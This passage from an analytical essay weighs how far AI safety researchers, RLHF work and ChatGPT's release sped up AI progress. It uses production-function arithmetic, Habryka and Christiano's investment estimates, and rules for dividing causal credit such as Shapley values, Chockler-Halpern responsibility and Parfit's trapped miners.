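Christiano's work falls between the two. He wanted a working version of RLHF so that researchers could study how it failed. People usually achieve more of what they aim at, so someone who only wanted faster progress might have chosen other projects. But Ngo sees very little difference between the RLHF papers and what a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done. Christiano himself expected further improvements to RLHF to keep making AI systems more useful. If a safety project happens to remove an obstacle to a product, the product arrives almost as soon as it would have if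 the researchers had been trying to build it.

It makes sense to use this premise as a discount that varies by project. Someone proving theorems about hypothetical agents might add a thousandth as much to capabilities as a full-time capabilities researcher, while someone training InstructGPT might add at least as much as that researcher.

### Average and marginal researchers

Economists describe how output depends on inputs with a production function. A simple one for AI research is

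progress per year = *A* × *L*^λ,

where *L* is the number of researchers and *A* covers everything else, such as computing power. The exponent λ is an elasticity: if the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent, the pace rises by about λ per cent. With λ at 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. With λ at 0.5, they make only 41 per cent more, because they duplicate one another's work and compete for the same easy discoveries.

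With *A* at 1 and λ at 0.5, 100 researchers make 10 units of progress a year, an average product of 0.1 units each. If one leaves, the total falls to about 9.95, so the marginal product, which is what the last researcher adds, is only about 0.05. With this function the marginal product is always λ times the average.

An input share values people at their average product, but the loss from their absence depends on their marginal product, which is how the third premise helps Christiano. If 5 per cent of researchers leave and λ is 0.5, the pace of progress falls to 0.95^0.5, or 97.5 per cent of what it was. Ten years' progress then takes 10.26 years, a delay of about three months. The delay is nearly seven weeks if λ is 0.25 and nearly five months if it is 0.75.

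The next table uses the 2023 head count and sets λ at 0.5. It varies how much a safety researcher contributes to capabilities compared with an ordinary capabilities researcher.

| Value of one safety researcher | Share of effective labour | Delay to ten years' progress without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 capabilities researchers | 0.03% | Half a day |
| 1 | 0.3% | 5 days |
| 10 | 2.9% | 8 weeks |
| 100 | 23% | 17 months |

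Christiano's second premise suggests the first row for a typical safety researcher, and Ngo's claim suggests the last. Changing λ from 0.25 to 0.75 changes these delays roughly threefold, while moving from the first row to the last multiplies them by nearly a thousand. Christiano and Ngo could therefore agree on the head count and on diminishing returns but still reach very different estimates of the effect.

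The same function can also convert a delay into the share of effective labour that would produce it. Over a ten-year period, Greenblatt's guess that OpenAI's effective altruists and longtermists sped AI up by six months to three years implies that they supplied 9 to 41 per cent of the field's effective labour. One commenter on Ngo's essay thinks the whole safety community sped AI up by 24 to 48 months at most, because other organisations had already begun to scale up. That upper limit implies a share of 31 to 49 per cent. Shares that large are impossible on a plain head count, so anyone who thinks the effect was years must also think that a few people contributed as much as hundreds or thousands of others.

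Because of diminishing returns, a person's effect also depends on when they join. With λ at 0.5, one more person adds ten times as much to a field of 100 as to a field of 10,000. In 2018, when DeepMind struggled to find research scientists who wanted to work on AGI, the relevant field was closer to 100 people. Christiano's third premise is much more likely to hold for someone joining a lab in 2026 than for someone who joined in 2018.

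### When research needs both people and computers

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and this can raise or lower the effect of losing some of them. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a year, and each researcher can design and run ten. If the lab has 120 researchers, computing power is the bottleneck, and 5 per cent of them (six people) could leave without reducing the number of experiments. If it has 80, people are the bottleneck, and losing 5 per cent of them (four people) would cut the number of experiments by 5 per cent, from 800 to 760.

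Real inputs are rarely this rigid. A gentler formula for inputs that are complements, meaning that each is more useful when there is more of the other, is

progress per year = 2 / (1/*C* + 1/*L*),

where *C* is computing power and *L* is labour, each measured so that they start at 1. Losing 5 per cent of the researchers at the start costs 2.6 per cent of the pace. If computing power grows tenfold while the number of researchers stays the same, the same loss costs 4.6 per cent. If the number of researchers grows tenfold instead, it costs only 0.5 per cent.

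Researchers are therefore most useful when computers are plentiful and people who know how to use them are scarce. This describes OpenAI in 2019 fairly well, when Microsoft's supercomputer was on its way. A researcher who also persuades an executive to buy computers adds to both talent and computing, and a formula that treats the two inputs as separate will understate that researcher's effect.

Recent estimates don't yet settle how easily one of the two inputs to AI progress can replace the other. Gundlach and colleagues credited the transformer with most of the savings in computing power that they could explain, but they did not measure how many researchers it takes to find such a technique. Their result suggests that a few ideas matter enormously, which makes an exponent on the number of researchers a crude summary.

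By 2026 opinion was divided on how much each input matters to progress. Ngo reports that Greenblatt, Christiano and the researcher Tom Davidson take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software extremely quickly without more chips. That could happen only if research labour can achieve a great deal with a fixed amount of computing power. Ngo doesn't expect such a singularity. Another commenter on *What just happened?* thinks that growing computing power can largely make up for a lack of good research judgement and new concepts. If so, the judgement of people like Amodei becomes less important as computing power grows. A third commenter says that chip factories are already at capacity, so extra money won't bring more hardware any sooner.

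A bottleneck limits what a group can do only if the group doesn't work on relieving it. Defenders of capabilities work often assumed that another input, such as chip supply, would limit its long-run effect. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the limit is always whichever input nobody in the community is working on yet. He points out that AI safety advocates in Washington have worked to make it easier for AI researchers to get visas, and that the investment firm Situational Awareness put $400 million into relieving a shortage in chip production. Other commenters dispute whether that firm belongs to the safety community. But if the community's members do work on every input, estimating their effects one at a time, with everything else held fixed, and adding them up will give too low a total.

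### When early work compounds

AI progress can compound, since a better model attracts money and people, who build a better one. Whether a small early push has an enormous effect later depends on how one measures the effect.

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every year and a group's work raises it by 5 per cent. The world then reaches every later level 26 days sooner, even as the gap in capability widens. If the measure were growing by only 10 per cent a year, the same 5 per cent gain would save about six months. When progress builds on itself, a contribution saves as much time as the field would have needed to make the same gain on its own. Early contributions can therefore save a lot of time, because the field was moving slowly then.

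The head start can also shrink. Chips get cheaper whether or not anyone trains a large language model, so a field that starts late can spend less to catch up. Christiano has used a version of this argument to defend early investment, comparing neglected language models to "dry tinder". If nobody invests, the easy improvements pile up, and progress is faster and more abrupt once people notice them. Investing now uses up some of those improvements and slows progress later.

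Ngo replies that in the most basic model of progress, things take time, so people who start earlier get further. He thinks Christiano's own work supports this, because Christiano argued that AI would gradually speed up AI research, which would make the gains from an early push compound.

A commenter defending Christiano says that this misreads the argument. In the commenter's account, everyone agreed that early work would bring advanced AI forward, but the claim was that progress at any given level of capability would then be slower, because AI would reach that level when less computing power was available. So a group might bring a particular level forward by a year and also lengthen the time between that level and the next. An estimate of "how much the community sped up AI" depends on the level of AI it refers to, and the effect on GPT-3 could be larger than the effect on a system ten years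 later.

### From $10 billion to two weeks

The debate contains one explicit attempt to convert a contribution into time. It began in the comments under Christiano's RLHF essay, where Oliver Habryka estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

When Christiano asked how much money was going into AI altogether, Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation came from how well products did. That would put the variation due to products like ChatGPT at $50 billion to $125 billion.

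Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He also pointed out that Habryka's calculation made the $10 billion figure look less plausible than it should have. When many independent causes push investment up or down, the squares of their effects add up, rather than the effects themselves. A typical swing of $100 billion could therefore come from 100 separate causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT needed to be only one of those hundred causes, which is a modest claim.

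An extra $10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on Habryka's total, a figure Christiano was probably willing to accept. He guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year. He said the effect depended on how fast investment was growing, how much of the growth would have happened anyway, how quickly returns diminish and how much skilled people matter. He put the effect of ChatGPT's release as a whole at between one and four weeks.

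He didn't show the calculation, but one can reconstruct it. Suppose the pace of progress rises with investment to the power λ, investment grows at a continuous rate *g*, and the goal is *T* years away. If investment is permanently higher by a fraction *x*, the time saved is roughly

(*x* / *g*) × (1 − e^(−λ*gT*)).

If investment isn't growing, the time saved is λ*xT*, so it rises with the length of the wait. If investment is growing fast, the second bracket is close to 1, so the time saved is about *x*/*g* and the value of λ hardly matters. *x*/*g* is how long the ordinary growth of investment would have taken to supply the same increase. The table gives the weeks saved by a permanent increase of 2 to 5 per cent, with λ at 0.5.

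| Yearly growth of investment | Goal three years away | Goal ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5–3.8 weeks | 5.1–12.6 weeks |
| 25 per cent | 1.3–3.2 | 3.1–7.6 |
| Doubling | 1.0–2.4 | 1.4–3.6 |
| Tripling | 0.8–1.9 | 0.9–2.3 |

Christiano's estimate that $10 billion a year would bring AGI one or two weeks closer is reasonable if AGI was close or investment was growing very fast. If AGI was distant and investment was growing slowly, the same spending would bring it a month or two closer. His estimate for a single year's increase is also reasonable. If investment doubled every year and AGI was three years away, that increase would save between a fifth and a half of a week.

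Habryka accepted the arithmetic but guessed that each dollar ChatGPT attracted would do 3 to 5 times as much to bring AGI forward as a dollar of ordinary AI investment. Much of the ChatGPT money would go directly towards AGI, he thought, whereas a good deal of ordinary investment pays for applications. His multiplier would turn one or two weeks into three to ten. After reading how quickly ChatGPT had gained users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half, which makes the range roughly 4 to 15 weeks.

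His multiplier rests on an earlier guess, which he called random, that a dollar spent on AGI research brings AGI forward ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. If 5 per cent of ordinary AI investment went to AGI research, 37 per cent of the money ChatGPT attracted would have to go there to make that money three times as potent per dollar as ordinary investment, and 69 per cent to make it five times as potent. Those are plausible fractions for money going to OpenAI and its rivals. But if more than a ninth of ordinary investment was already going to AGI research, a factor of five would be impossible even if every dollar ChatGPT attracted went there.

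None of these adjustments takes the effect past a few months. The result depends on an assumption they all share, that ChatGPT added money to investment that would have grown at the same rate without it. If ChatGPT instead raised the growth rate, so that investment doubled every year for three years when it would otherwise have grown by 50 per cent a year, investment would have reached eight times its starting level in three years rather than about five. The effect on investment would then be about two years, and no reasonable choice of λ or of Habryka's multiplier would matter as much.

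Habryka saw this possibility, and mentioned a long tail of less likely cases in which ChatGPT made an enormous difference to the race between companies. He thought that extra investment probably leads to more investment later. Christiano also suspected that the people ChatGPT drew into the field might matter more than any change in the date of AGI.

### The investment that followed

Habryka's $10 billion now looks very low as a forecast of dollars. OpenAI's 2026 round brought in $122 billion, and Anthropic has raised about $258 billion since its first two rounds. If ChatGPT was responsible for only 2.6 per cent of that combined money, it accounts for the whole $10 billion, without counting spending by Google, Meta or Microsoft. According to *What just happened?*, AI investment made up 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend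 more on buildings and equipment than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas.

Even so, the forecast of weeks could still be right. If investment doubles every year and ChatGPT moved the whole path forward by four weeks, the top of Christiano's range, then investment is 5.5 per cent higher in every later year. On Habryka's total for 2023, that is $11 billion to $27 billion. Three years later, the same four weeks would add eight times as much. A small change in timing can therefore add a huge sum of money, and adding up the dollars invested after ChatGPT exaggerates its effect if most of them would have been invested anyway.

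The size of the boom doesn't show what caused it, either. Investors were also responding to GPT-4, to later models that could write software, and to revenue from customers. A 2026 total using Habryka's broad definition would show how fast investment grew, but measuring the safety community's effect would still require a believable estimate of how fast investment would have grown without that community.

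The behaviour of particular companies is more informative. Google's leaders took up Jeff Dean's proposal for one giant model only after ChatGPT alarmed them. This looks like a change in the trend at one of the few companies able to spend as much as OpenAI, which supports Habryka's view. Its effect on the pace of AI depends on how long Google would have waited without ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have alarmed the same executives a few months later, Christiano's estimate of weeks is too low by a few months at most.

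## From an effect on progress to causal responsibility

Even if everyone agreed that ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by four weeks, they could still disagree about who was responsible. Safety researchers at OpenAI had developed much of the training method, Microsoft had paid for the computers, and Google's researchers had invented the transformer. Without any one of them, there might have been no ChatGPT in 2022, so each has some claim to all four weeks. Shares of money or people avoid this overlap because they always add up to 100 per cent, so people may be tempted to treat the safety community's portion of those inputs as its share of the responsibility.

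### Four rules

The simplest rule credits each contributor with a share of the result equal to their share of the input. In an example from Carter's *Dilemmas*, you and a friend save 100 lives together, and each of you gets credit for 50. Calculating this proportional share doesn't require guessing what would otherwise have happened.

The counterfactual difference compares the world as it is with a world that lacks the contributor. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as

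impact of a contributor = value of the world − value of the world without the contributor.

Estimates of how many weeks or years the community saved measure a counterfactual difference, and people who think deep learning would have advanced just as fast without the community put that difference at zero. The counterfactual differences of individual contributors don't have to add up to the whole. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so the world would still have had it if only one of them had. Each man's counterfactual difference is therefore zero, even though the two of them invented it.

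The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, uses many such comparisons. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and record how much each adds on arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders in which they could arrive:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S)].

Here *n* is the number of contributors, S is any group that leaves out contributor *i*, |S| is its size, and *v* is the value a group produces. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. Sempere favours this rule because it is the only one with these four simple properties: the values add up to the total, contributors who would add the same to every group get the same value, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor to two separate projects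 gets the sum of the values from each.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a contributor's degree of responsibility for an event that either happens or doesn't. The degree is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes needed before the event depends on that contributor, or zero if the contributor was not a cause. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any one of the remaining votes was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

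Being ready to cause an outcome isn't enough to be responsible for it. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and smashes it. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the outcome would have depended on her if Billy had not thrown. Billy's is zero, even though his rock would have smashed the bottle a moment later if hers had missed.

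*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, including a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's rule predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. This shows that the rule matches people's intuitions, but those intuitions may be wrong.

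### Three backers and one company

Three backers give a company $10 million, $45 million and $45 million. Each can give only the full amount or nothing, and the company survives if it gets enough. The small backer supplies 10 per cent of the money. To apply the other three rules, we also have to know how much the company needed.

Suppose it needed $50 million. Without the small backer it would still have had $90 million, so the small backer made no counterfactual difference. If the small backer is A and the others are B and C, the Shapley value depends on whose money takes the total past $50 million in each order in which the three could contribute.

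| Order of arrival | Running total | Who takes it past 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10, 55, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 10, 55, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 45, 55, 100 | A |
| C, A, B | 45, 55, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 45, 90, 100 | C |
| C, B, A | 45, 90, 100 | B |

A's contribution secures the company's survival in two of the six orders, so A's Shapley value is one third of the company. To calculate A's degree of responsibility, suppose B withdraws. The company then has 55 with A and 45 without A, so its survival depends on A. It took one change to create that dependence, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + 1), or one half.

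If the company needed $80 million, B and C were enough on their own, and neither could have reached $80 million with only A's help. A is not decisive in any order or after any withdrawal, so all three numbers are zero. If the company needed $92 million, it needed everyone. Without A it would have been $2 million short, so A's counterfactual difference is the whole company. Whoever arrives last takes the total past $92 million, and A is last in two of the six orders, so A's Shapley value is one third. A is decisive without any change to the others' contributions, so A's degree of responsibility is 1.

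| Company needs | Backer | Share of money | Counterfactual difference | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | Small | 10% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| $50m | Each large one | 45% | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| $80m | Small | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $80m | Each large one | 45% | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| $92m | Small | 10% | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| $92m | Each large one | 45% | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

A backer's share of the funding, whether 10 or 45 per cent, therefore doesn't determine any of the other numbers. When the company needs 50 or 92, the small backer gets the same result as the large ones under every rule except the proportional one. Likewise, we can't work out Open Philanthropy's responsibility from its fifth of OpenAI's early donations without knowing how much OpenAI needed and who else would have paid.

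The results also depend on what the backers could have done instead. Suppose the company needed 80 and B could have given 30 rather than 45. The company would then have had 85 with A's gift and 75 without it, so this one change makes A decisive. A's degree of responsibility rises from zero to one half, although nobody's actual gift has changed. Chockler and Halpern consider a version of their definition that rules out unreasonable changes, but whoever builds the model still has to decide which changes are reasonable.

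### When a share does match an effect

Share and effect are equal when every unit of input adds the same amount, whatever the others supply, and nobody replaces a missing contributor. If the three backers were buying vaccine doses at a fixed price, the small one would pay for 10 per cent of the doses. Without that backer, there would be 10 per cent fewer doses, and its Shapley value would also be 10 per cent.

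They can also agree on average when nobody knows where a threshold lies. Suppose the company's need was equally likely to be any amount up to $100 million. The small backer was decisive only if the company needed more than $90 million, which has a 10 per cent chance. The small backer's Shapley value is one third if the need was up to $10 million, between $45 million and $55 million, or above $90 million, and zero otherwise, so it also averages 10 per cent. The degree of responsibility differs, averaging 18 per cent for the small backer and 71 per cent for each large one.

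People usually know something about the threshold, such as how many months of cash a company has left. AI research also has diminishing returns. If progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, and ten of a hundred equally good researchers leave, progress falls by about 5 per cent. Their Shapley values still add up to 10 per cent of the total, because the method gives equal contributors equal credit. For interchangeable researchers, it gives the same shares as a simpler head count.

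### How climate researchers divide up warming

In 1997 Brazil proposed that industrialised countries divide emission cuts according to how much each had contributed to global warming. Researchers who tried to calculate those contributions found that the effects can't just be added together. The heating caused by carbon dioxide rises with the logarithm of its concentration, so each extra part per million adds less than the one before.

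The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 278 parts per million before industrialisation to roughly 420. In a simplified case where ten countries each caused a tenth of the rise, removing one country's part would reduce the extra heating by 8.3 per cent. If that country had been the only emitter, it would have caused 12.1 per cent as much extra heating as all ten did together. Added up over the ten countries, the first method accounts for only 83 per cent of the extra heating, and the second for 121 per cent.

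One solution is to remove each country's emissions in turn and scale the results to add up to 100 per cent. Another is to calculate the effect of a very small cut by each country and divide the warming in the same proportions. Researchers can also add emissions in historical order, which assigns early emitters more heating per tonne.

For carbon dioxide, the choice makes less difference than the example suggests. As emissions accumulate, the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of them, which roughly offsets the logarithmic relationship between concentration and warming. Warming is therefore nearly proportional to the total ever emitted, and a country's share of that total is a fair guide to its share of the warming from carbon dioxide. Much of the disagreement is about when to start counting, which other gases to include, and whether to assign emissions from manufacturing to the country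 that makes the goods or the one that buys them.

These methods help to divide a total when the underlying physics is well understood. They are less useful for deciding whether someone else would have taken a contributor's place. Climate researchers usually hold other countries' emissions fixed when they remove one country's emissions from the calculation, although in reality, if one country stopped buying oil, the price would fall and others would burn more. The dispute about AI is mainly over what others would have done.

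### Parfit's trapped miners

The best-known argument against proportional credit is in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). The philosopher Derek Parfit calls it the "share-of-the-total" view and argues that people who follow it will sometimes let others die for no reason.

In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners. Four people standing on a platform would provide just enough weight to raise the lift and save them all. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform.

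On the share-of-the-total view, you get credit for 25 lives if you join the four and ten if you leave, so you should join. But the miners will survive either way, and the other ten will die if you join. Counting your counterfactual difference gives the right answer, because you save ten more lives by leaving than by joining.

Parfit then changes the case so that there is no fifth person and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners is still 25, so on this view you should leave to save the 50, even though the 100 miners will then die.

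A person may have to choose between a lab job that an equally good candidate would otherwise take and a project that nobody else would do. That person is in much the same position as the rescuer in the first case, and dividing the lab's achievements by its number of staff doesn't show which choice is better.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post, uses a similar argument against Wenar, a critic of effective altruism. In its example, you can either get someone to tell a friend to pull three children out of ponds, or buy a rope and pull out two yourself. If the three people involved in the first choice split the credit equally, you get credit for saving one child, compared with two for the second choice, so splitting credit favours the choice that saves fewer children.

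In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit held that an act that makes no difference can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Suppose two gunmen shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed the victim. Neither gunman made the outcome worse, but on this view both acted wrongly. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), the philosopher Eggleston considers this inconsistent. If merely taking part can matter morally, that seems to bring back something Parfit had rejected along with proportional credit. Parfit himself had second thoughts in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does together.

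### The case for sharing credit

Sempere's case for Shapley values begins with an example of how following counterfactual differences can lead people to choose a worse plan. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund one project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project that does 10, for a total of 20. But if each expects the other to join the shared project, each sees a counterfactual difference of 15 for joining and 10 for going alone. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the shared project and 10 for a separate one, which favours the separate projects.

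The same problem arises with harm. In 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2, Sempere imagined ten people each copying the model and releasing it. The first release does all the damage, 10 million units. None of the ten makes a difference, since the other nine would have released the model anyway. The Shapley value assigns 1 million units of damage to each person.

Richard Ngo's account of 2022 has the same structure. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could each have launched a popular chatbot, and any of them would have done so if the others had not, then each lab's counterfactual effect is zero, though their combined effect could still be very large. Measuring the safety community's effect therefore requires imagining all its members removed together, because adding up their individual effects could give zero even if the community as a whole was decisive.

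But the labs may not have been equally willing to launch. A commenter on *What just happened?* says that, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. If so, the difference OpenAI made by releasing ChatGPT depends on how long Anthropic would otherwise have kept waiting.

Readers of Sempere's essay raised Parfit's objection. If Bob has already paid for the shared project, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by going alone, but she would choose the 10 under a simple use of Shapley values. A defender replied that Bob's payment is then fixed, so Alice is the only contributor left, and with one contributor the Shapley value equals the counterfactual difference. The same reply covers the trapped miners, because the fifth rescuer is certain to step in.

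This keeps the rule but concedes most of Parfit's point, because anyone applying the rule must first decide which of the other people's choices are still open, and that is a question about counterfactuals. Another reply was that large funders deal with one another year after year and adjust to each other's plans, so their decisions are seldom fixed for long. That's a good reason for funders to agree on how to share credit, but it doesn't help anyone facing a single choice.

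*Cooperative or competitive altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases of cooperation. Sempere (2020) is less sure, and lists in *Shapley Values II* several reasonable requirements that the Shapley value doesn't meet. No other rule has the Shapley value's four basic properties, so no rule can have all four and also meet every requirement on Sempere's list.

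One of these failures is that the division of credit can ignore differences in effort. Suppose a charitable project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and phones Anna, who supplies all the money and does all the work. If both the call and the work were necessary, Peter gets half the credit, the same as if he had split the money and work evenly with her. Eliezer Yudkowsky's introduction of Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel raises the same problem. If DeepMind needed both the introduction and the £1.4 million from Thiel's firm, and nothing else, Yudkowsky and the firm would each get half the credit.

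The results also change when contributors merge. In the three-backer example, suppose B and C combine into one fund. If the company needed $50 million, the fund could save it alone, and the two large backers' joint Shapley value would rise from two thirds to one. If the company needed $92 million, the fund and the small backer would both be necessary, and the fund's value would fall to one half. The safety community's credit therefore depends on whether we count it as one contributor or several hundred, and the rule doesn't determine which to use.

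Sempere also applies the rule to hiring. Suppose an organisation creates a post worth 100 units of good, and several equally suitable people with nothing else to do apply for it. No applicant makes a counterfactual difference, because another would take the job. With three applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3. With seven, the figures should be 87.5 and 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, which are the values for six.) With many applicants, nearly all the credit goes to whoever created the post. On this rule, founding a lab deserves far more credit or blame than joining one that could easily have hired someone else.

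When one funder's money attracts another's, which is called leverage, their counterfactual differences can add up to more than the value they created together. In Sempere's example, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. The counterfactual difference is $1.2 million for the Against Malaria Foundation and $400,000 for the Gates Foundation, which together exceed the $1.4 million spent on nets by $200,000. Working together added $200,000 of value, and the Shapley value splits this equally, giving the Against Malaria Foundation $1.1 million and the Gates Foundation $300,000. Crediting both a lab's early backers and its later investors with all the later money would be the same kind of double counting.

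The greatest practical difficulty with the Shapley value is that it requires a guess about every possible group of contributors, while the counterfactual difference requires a guess about only one imaginary world. With 20 contributors there are more than a million groups, including one with Nvidia and OpenAI but no Google. Any doubts about estimates of what would have happened without the safety community therefore apply even more strongly to the Shapley value.

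### Causal and moral responsibility

None of these rules shows whether anyone did wrong. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted immorally also means asking what else he could have done and what would have happened if he had.

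Chockler and Halpern account for foresight in a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. For example, a doctor who kills a patient with a drug isn't excused by not knowing about a side effect that any competent doctor would have checked for.

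By this measure, researchers can deserve different amounts of blame for the same work depending on when they did it. Suppose a researcher in 2017 saw a 5 per cent chance that human feedback would prove essential to a product that set off a race, and otherwise expected it to have no effect on a race. The researcher's degree of blame for the race would be 5 per cent, even if the technique did prove essential. Someone turning GPT-3 into a question-answering system in 2021 should probably have put the chance higher.

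Ngo has shifted slightly on how foreseeable the harm was. In the discussion under *What just happened?*, a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs, had praised the early RLHF research. Ngo was surprised, and said this might move him a bit from thinking that things had gone predictably badly towards thinking that the research was "a reasonable bet at the time". But Yudkowsky had praised only the 2020 paper on summaries, mainly for recognising that the method would break down if pushed too far and for measuring when.

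People whose work had the same effect may have had different intentions. Sam Marks of Anthropic compares some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also make their army better at fighting. They foresee the harm but don't intend it. Ngo likes the comparison and extends it. He imagines the new weapons being so accurate that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and improving them becoming the normal career for anyone who wants to prevent war. He thinks that at that point a movement can no longer tell its sincere members from those who are rationalising or lying.

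The alternatives matter because "made things worse" needs a comparison. Lukas, another commenter, thinks people should be accused of achieving the opposite of their goal only if they did worse than they would have by doing nothing. Others compare what the community did with what it could easily have done instead, such as refusing all capabilities work. Suppose, with invented scores, that the world's understanding of alignment would be at 10 if the community had never existed, is now at 13, and would be at 18 at the same level of AI capability if its members had done only safety work. The community has then raised the score by 3 and missed a chance to raise it by another 5. Lukas draws a parallel with animal welfare. Animals would be better off if every effective altruist worked on animal welfare, but nobody concludes from this that effective altruists have harmed them.

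### Whether to trust counterfactuals at all

Ngo doesn't try to settle the matter by calculation because he distrusts counterfactuals. He compares arguments about marginal impact to the pitch of a fund manager who agrees that the market is in a bubble but promises to invest your money while prices are still rising and sell before the crash. The manager can't easily predict when other investors will sell, because they are all trying to predict one another.

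He wants the community to treat any appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate as rationalisation by default. He would make an exception for people who have shown great integrity, such as those who could be trusted to blow the whistle on their own employer.

Lukas objects that Ngo can't leave out the size of the harm. The people Ngo criticises mostly agree that speeding up AI is bad, other things being equal, but think the benefits of their work outweighed the harm. To show that they were wrong by their own standards, Ngo has to compare the harm with the benefits, not just prove that they sped AI up.

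Ngo answered that his main complaint was about the amount of rationalisation, not the amount of harm. Lukas accepted that one can sometimes expose rationalisation without a full accounting, by showing that someone's arguments are very bad or keep changing. As an example, another commenter said that people lose credibility, whatever the final balance, if they say they will advance alignment faster than capabilities, mostly advance capabilities, and then say the real benefit is having safety-minded people in power. But Lukas did not think Christiano's essay on RLHF was bad enough to count as rationalisation, and he did not want a rule so strict that it excluded useful work along with the excuses.

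Marks also asked for a fuller account of the benefits, because he can think of many ways things could be worse now. For example, models might not write out their reasoning in language people can read, or they might be excellent at making money but useless for investigating other AI systems. Ngo agrees that much has gone better than expected, but attributes most of that to luck.

Lukas has the better argument about harm. Saying that a group brought about the opposite of what it wanted is a causal claim, and Ngo makes several. He calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI, which means little unless AI would otherwise have advanced more slowly. He can't reasonably use that counterfactual against the labs while forbidding them to use others in their defence. His argument is stronger when he limits himself to people's honesty, because evidence such as shifting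 justifications and broken promises doesn't depend on knowing what would otherwise have happened.

Ngo's proposed replacement doesn't avoid the problem either. He suggests that people assume they are choosing for many others as well as themselves, partly because others will copy them and partly because similar people tend to reason alike. This would stop each lab from excusing itself by pointing to the other two. But people would still have to imagine what would happen if everyone like them did the same, and they imagine different things. One commenter pictured everyone who worries about AI leaving the field and concluded that the people building it would be less careful. Lukas noticed that the commenter had used Ngo's principle to reach the opposite conclusion.

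One safeguard would be to use the same counterfactual for harms and benefits. A commenter complains of "accounting fraud" by people who count the good effects of their work as counterfactual but not the bad ones. If another lab would have released a chatbot within months, the releasing lab is responsible for only a few months of the chatbot's harms and benefits. Another commenter argues that people who fear rationalisation should use standard methods, such as those of economics, because others can check the work.

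Ngo's most practical suggestion is that people publicly state which beliefs their decisions depend on, and say so when those beliefs prove false or they change their minds. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to advance capabilities, the company's staff and the wider community could have responded properly when it began advancing them.
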